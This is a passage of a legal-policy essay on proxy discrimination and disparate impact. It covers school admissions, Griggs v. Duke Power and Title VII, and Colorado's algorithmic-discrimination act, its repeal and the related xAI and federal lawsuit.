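Their disagreement about purpose is difficult because places are limited, so anyone who wants a larger share for one group must accept a smaller share for others. Xinis treated the two as inseparable when she allowed the claim against the field test. It seems fairer to ask whether officials would still have wanted the rule if it had brought in poorer children without changing the racial mix. In the case of the field test, some board members probably would not have, since they complained that it had barely raised black and Hispanic enrolment. The parents have no comparable remarks from the officials who designed the lottery.

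Even damaging remarks may not be enough to prove a racial motive. The board's brief cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the government's decision to end temporary protection for Haitian immigrants. President Trump had repeatedly insulted Haiti and Haitians, but the Court found that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. If Covid is as strong an explanation for the lottery, the same reasoning should protect the county.

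### Fagan's weakest proxy

Frank Fagan, an American law professor, proposes a test that depends less on what officials said. Under this test, when several tools serve a lawful goal equally well, an organisation should use the one with the weakest *total proxy power*, or reliance on its variables' links to a protected characteristic.

His example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default from two facts, whether they have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they have. Each fact explains half of the variation in defaults. A statistician then adds marital status to the model, and both facts lose all their predictive power. They had predicted defaults only because they indicated who was divorced. If the bank could predict defaults equally well from something less closely linked to divorce, it should switch.

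Suppose Montgomery County's goal is to find children who will do well in the magnet programmes, and that it compares three rules for entering the lottery. The figures are invented:

| Rule | Entrants who would do well | Predictive power lost when race is added |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold varies with the school's poverty | 80% | 30% |
| Threshold varies with the family's income | 80% | 15% |
| One threshold for everyone | 83% | 25% |

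Fagan's test favours family income over school poverty, because the two rules are equally accurate and income depends less on race. It does not automatically favour a single threshold, since test scores can be proxies for race too. In this example the single threshold is slightly more accurate than the income rule but has more proxy power. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power to handle such trade-offs.

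The test could also provide evidence of purpose. Fagan asks how anyone can innocently use a variable that tracks race closely but does little for a lawful goal. If the county had known that family income worked as well as school poverty and had still rejected it, a judge could reasonably suspect that the county wanted the racial effect. But the test offers little help in deciding which goals are lawful, and Fagan mostly takes those goals as given. If a school may aim at a particular racial mix, the variable that best serves that goal may be the one with the most proxy power.

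Fagan would have plaintiffs find the better tool, provided they can get the data to test it. The Montgomery County parents obtained the 93rd and 60th percentile figures through a public records request and submitted them only after Xinis dismissed their case. The Fourth Circuit then declined to consider that evidence because the parents had not properly developed their argument about it.

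## Colorado's AI law: whether preventing unequal outcomes is itself unequal treatment

The parents in Montgomery County have to prove a discriminatory purpose because they are suing under the Constitution, but workers who sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination statute, can rely on disparate impact. In 2024 Colorado applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence, requiring companies to guard against software that produces unlawful differences between groups. Two years later the federal government argued in court that this law was itself discriminatory, because a company can even out its results by race only by paying attention to race. Colorado repealed the law before any judge ruled on that argument, but the argument applies equally to Title VII.

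### The power station at Draper

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the source of the American doctrine of disparate impact, began when 13 of the 14 black employees at a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, sued the company. Until 1965 Duke Power had employed black people only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. In 1966 the 81 workers in those departments were all white, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. That August the company promoted its first black worker out of Labor, a high school graduate who had been there since 1953.

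The company had dropped its colour bar in 1965 but then required a high school diploma of anyone transferring out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also introduced two general aptitude tests for new recruits to the better departments. It soon let existing workers without a diploma take the tests instead, but set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

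The Supreme Court's opinion (FindLaw, 2024) gives figures for both kinds of requirement. The diploma figures cover men in North Carolina in 1960. The test figures come from another case, in which an employer used a set of tests that included the two that Duke Power used.

| Requirement | White people who met it | Black people who met it | Black rate as a share of the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
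| High school diploma | 34% | 12% | 35% |
| Aptitude tests | 58% | 6% | 10% |

The appeals court found that Duke Power had applied its standards fairly to both races and had no discriminatory purpose. Treating likes alike still helped some of the plaintiffs. White workers hired into other departments before the diploma rule existed had never needed a diploma, so the company could not demand one from Black workers who had joined the Labor department in the same period. Black workers without a diploma who had joined later got no relief.

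The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger traced the gap to inferior segregated schools and compared the company's offer to the fable in which a stork and a fox are offered milk in a vessel only one of them can use. Duke Power was paying two-thirds of the tuition of employees who went back to finish high school, but the Court held that good intentions were not a defense.

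Duke Power lost because it had never studied whether its requirements were related to the work. White employees without diplomas were doing their jobs satisfactorily and getting their share of promotions. Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", which is close to Aristotle's test of relevance. He denied that Congress had told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their race. Under *Griggs*, unequal results therefore determine which requirements an employer must justify. A formalist can agree that job requirements should have reasons, but may object to using racial results to decide which employers must give them.

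Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, objects that in its 1971 opinion the Court deferred to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which helps administer Title VII, and cited only one provision of the statute, in an unexplained footnote. The criticism is reasonable, but it matters less now that Congress has added disparate impact to the statute.

### Three stages of proof

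Congress did so in 1991, partly in response to *Wards Cove* (1989). Non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had relied on evidence that the cannery jobs were held mostly by non-white workers and the other jobs in the business mostly by white workers. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, because employers judged on raw figures would resort to quotas. Congress kept that requirement but reversed the Court's ruling that workers had to disprove the employer's justification.

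The present text, in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

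If nobody can separate the elements of a decision for analysis, the worker may challenge the whole process as one practice. This could help in challenging a hiring model that combines hundreds of details about each applicant. In an archived guidance document, the EEOC (2025) applied the doctrine to hiring software.

### What Colorado asked of companies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined *algorithmic discrimination* as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people because of a protected characteristic. It protected more characteristics than Title VII, including age, disability, genetic information and limited proficiency in English. The act covered "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially influenced important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care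 and similar matters.

The act required developers of such systems, and the companies that used them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell their customers what kind of data they had trained a system on, how they had tested it for discrimination and what its limitations were. Deployers had to assess each system's impact every year and check that it was not discriminating. They also had to warn people before using a system on them, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

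A company that met the act's specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the state attorney general could sue. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid much of the paperwork if they met certain conditions.

The definition excluded a company's use of AI solely to test for and prevent discrimination. It also excluded using AI solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

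None of this required equal results. The word "unlawful" also meant that a company had to consult other laws to learn which differences were forbidden. An employer that used a model and hired fewer people from one group would not have caused an unlawful impact under Title VII if it could satisfy all three stages of that statute. The word also left the act vague about characteristics that other statutes cover less clearly, such as limited English.

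Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations, according to Workforce Bulletin, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could agree only to postpone it from February to June 2026.

### Two arguments from the federal government

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. It argued that the act restricted free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The federal government joined the case on 24 April, relying only on equal protection.

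According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the government argued that the act compelled discrimination, because companies would have to use race, sex and other characteristics to avoid unequal outcomes. It also argued that the act authorised discrimination, because the exemption for diversity let companies deliberately favour some groups.

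According to the government's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the compulsion would come from fear of liability. A company that monitors its results will inevitably find disparities and adjust its system until they disappear, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

But a company can respond to a disparity in several ways, and they do not all treat people differently. Take an employer that uses software to hire 200 people from 1,000 applicants, 500 of them white and 500 black. It now uses model A and could switch to model B, or keep model A and set a different pass mark for each race. The figures are invented:

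| Method | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Hires who do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, one pass mark | 140 | 60 | 160 |
| Model B, one pass mark | 115 | 85 | 160 |
| Model A, separate pass marks | 115 | 85 | 156 |

### Checking results by group

If the employer only counts its hires by race, the counting doesn't change any applicant's score or decision. Changing an applicant's race in the records would affect only the audit.

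A formalist has good reason to want such audits, because they often provide the first evidence that software is using a proxy for race. One such audit exposed the flaw in the American hospitals' scores.

The federal government's objection is really to how employers respond once they have recorded unequal outcomes. An employer that has recorded hiring rates of 28 per cent for white applicants and 12 per cent for black applicants has created evidence that a claimant could use against it, so it has a motive to change the rates. But it can instead gather evidence that model A is justified, and if it does make a change, whether anyone is treated unequally depends on which change it makes.

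### Choosing between equally accurate models

Under model B, 25 fewer white applicants get jobs. Carl, who is white, would have been hired under model A but misses out under model B. Model B does not use race, so he would also have missed out if he had been black with the same application. He had no prior claim to be assessed by model A either, since a black applicant who does better under model B could equally insist on model B.

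The case against the switch depends on why the employer made it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, holds that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On this view, an employer that picks model B because doing so means hiring more black applicants discriminates against Carl. The opinion relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the Thomas Jefferson High School case, and partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which applies strict scrutiny if race played a role in a government's decision.

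This is difficult to reconcile with the third stage of Title VII, which the same opinion accepts. Under that stage, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. To avoid liability, it has to compare the two models' racial results and choose model B because of them. The government's lawyers could answer that an employer who insists on model A for no business reason probably wants the disparity, so the third stage is a way to detect hidden intent. But that answer treats refusing model B as a sign of discrimination, which makes it hard to argue that choosing model B is also discrimination.

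Timing also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. An employer that chooses model B before anyone applies is doing much the same, while one that switches after model A has selected Carl is closer to what New Haven did.

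Models are rarely exactly equal in accuracy. If only 157 of model B's hires would do well, the employer would give up three good workers to hire 25 more black applicants by choosing model B. Title VII would not require that choice, provided the employer could justify model A, because model B would no longer be equally effective. Colorado's act did not specify how much accuracy a company might have to give up to show reasonable care. A court would probably have followed Title VII in employment cases, but a company could not be sure of that.

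### Changing scores by group

Separate pass marks produce the same racial totals as model B, but they decide some individual cases by race, as separate thresholds for patients do. A white applicant who narrowly misses his pass mark would have got a job if he had been black. This is disparate treatment, and the federal government would have a strong case against a state that required it.

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so Colorado could not have required them to set separate pass marks. The state act left employers free to comply with federal law, and therefore gave them no reason to think that separate pass marks were an acceptable way to take reasonable care.

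A harder case lies between model B and separate pass marks. Engineers can retrain model A with a penalty for unequal hiring rates, using applicants' race during training but not when the model scores new applicants. The same formula then applies to everyone, but it may now add five points for attending a historically black college, because that reduces the penalty. White graduates of the college would get the points too, but there are few of them. Eastleigh's council also applied one rule to everyone at its swimming pool, and that rule still depended on sex.

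One way to tell the two kinds of retraining apart is to check whether a new feature helps predict who will do the job well. The extra points for attending the college correct a mistake if the old model undervalued it because recruiters had never hired from it, but they are hard to defend as anything except a preference if attendance doesn't help predict job performance.

### Whether correction makes results false

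In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump claimed that Colorado's act forces AI models "to produce false results". The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, until March 2026 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs.

This objection depends on a model's output being accurate before anyone corrects it. The hospitals' cost scores were misleading from the start, and a hiring model can be too. Two warehouse workers each pack 60 boxes an hour, and their manager gives the white worker 8 out of 10 and the black worker 7. A model may predict such ratings perfectly and still rank the black worker lower. If the employer trains the model on boxes packed instead, the employer will probably hire more black applicants, and the model will better predict who packs boxes quickly.

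The objection is much stronger if the gap in performance is real. The employer could then equalise its hiring rates only by passing over some faster packers. Neither Title VII nor Colorado's act required this if packing speed was a real business need.

### Fear of liability

The Office of Legal Counsel answers that employers may not trust their own defence. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, and proving that a requirement is justified costs money. Suppose an employer thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of losing a case that would cost it $4 million, and statisticians would cost $150,000. Defending its hiring model would then cost $350,000 on average. If quietly evening out its hires between groups would cost only $100,000 in weaker staff, the employer may do that even though it would almost certainly have won.

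This is a serious objection to an uncertain legal standard. But the calculation leaves out the risk that white applicants will sue the employer for balancing its hires by race, as New Haven's firefighters did. *Ames* has since made such suits easier in some regions by removing the extra burden on majority plaintiffs. An employer therefore faces legal risk whether it leaves the disparity alone or balances by race, and its safest course is to collect good evidence about its model.

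Colorado's act put less pressure on companies than Title VII does. It gave individuals no new right to sue, and a company that found and cured a violation through its own testing had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk management framework. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) said the act required companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact". This description omits the word "unlawful", which makes the duty sound much broader than it was.

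### The exemption for diversity

xAI complained, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that the act made companies distinguish discrimination "that Colorado disfavors" from discrimination "that Colorado favors". The exemption's wording supports a more modest reading. An engineering firm might use software to find candidates at colleges where it has never recruited, and so increase its applicants from 500 to 600. With 50 jobs available, each applicant's average chance falls from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. But more competition is not unequal treatment if the firm then judges all 600 by one standard.

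The act applied only to systems that influenced important decisions, so it may not have covered software that merely invited people to apply. On the modest reading, the exemption would then have done very little. A company might have argued for a broader reading that covered shortlisting. It could have tried to describe replacing 20 men with 20 women on a shortlist of fixed length as expanding the pool, though that would be a poor description.

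The exemption would not have made such a shortlist lawful, because the act preserved claims under other laws and Title VII protects men and women alike. But the attorney general could not have used this act on the men's behalf. Although the exemption did not name any race or sex, officials could hardly apply the words "redress historical discrimination" without deciding which groups had suffered it. South Africa's constitution allows this kind of asymmetry, whereas American courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race.

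This would have made the exemption more vulnerable than the duty of care, at least if courts had adopted the broader reading. The exemption was also easier to fix, since legislators could have deleted the clause, or limited it to advertising and outreach, and kept the rest of the law.

### What Colorado enacted instead

The Colorado General Assembly replaced the whole act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May. The new law drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It also drops the exemption for diversity, since there is no longer a duty for it to limit. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the old act had critics across the political spectrum, and both Polis and the attorney general, Philip Weiser,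 had expressed doubts about it.

Under the new act, a company must tell people before it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to override the decision and must not default to the software's output.

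These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they do little to reveal a disparity between groups. A company could reject 300 people for gaps in their employment, 240 of them women, and give each person an accurate explanation. None of the explanations would show that most of those rejected were women, and the new act does not require the company to count rejections by sex.

The act defines some adverse decisions by comparing a person's terms with those offered to "similarly situated consumers", but does not specify who counts as similarly situated. Its coverage is also narrow. It excludes advertising, so it would not cover Facebook's delivery of job adverts. Its employment provisions apply only where there is an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, so they would not cover self-employed couriers like Deliveroo's riders. Most health-care providers in Colorado only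 have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology, but they must disclose more about decisions on financial assistance.

The act makes clear that using software is no excuse for discrimination. Someone who sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws can hold both the developer of a system and the company that used it responsible, and a court will divide the fault between them. The developer is liable only if the company used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Neither can use a contract between them to pass on liability for its own discriminatory conduct.

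### Where the suit stands

The replacement removed both provisions that the federal government had attacked. On 27 April, before the replacement passed, a magistrate judge paused the case at the parties' request and barred Weiser from enforcing the old act or any replacement enacted in the same session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet requested the injunction and has 28 days to do so once the state finishes its rules.

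The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November 2026, shows no such request and no ruling. Its latest entry, from 2 October, concerns a lawyer's withdrawal. The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the attorney general's rules on explanations and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the act. xAI could still challenge the new disclosure duties as compelled speech, but it would need a new equal protection argument.

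### Federal enforcement and private claims

Colorado's retreat came during a broader federal one. In April 2025 Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Individuals could not bring these cases instead, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that they could not sue to enforce such regulations.

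Title VII is harder for a president to change because disparate impact is in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel instead reinterpreted the statute. According to its June opinion, a disparity should lead to liability only when it points to probable intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, a practice passes if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively related to the job.

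Duke Power might have won on its tests under that standard. A vice president testified that the company thought its requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, which is a rational purpose. The workers could have replied that the company probably meant to keep them out, since it had openly discriminated before and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the lower courts had found no such intent, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place.

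The presumption also fits Title VII badly. The statute requires an employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and defines that word as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. Presuming in the employer's favour reverses the burden Congress placed on employers in 1991. The opinion defends its reading as a way to keep the statute constitutional, and judges may eventually agree. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same constitutional concern in *Ricci*, but the Supreme Court has not struck down disparate impact.

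The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. A worker can still bring a disparate-impact claim against an employer with at least 15 employees after filing a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency declines to take the case. A successful claimant can obtain back pay and a change in the practice, but not punitive damages. The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate-impact claims under the federal statutes on housing discrimination and on age discrimination in employment.

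Without the agency's help, though, claimants must find and pay for their own evidence, unlike Mr Essop's group. Colorado's original act would have required companies to write impact assessments every year. The public would have had no right to see the copies given to the attorney general, but a claimant could have asked a court to order the assessments' disclosure. Under the replacement, a rejected applicant may have to sue before she can learn how the software scored everyone else.
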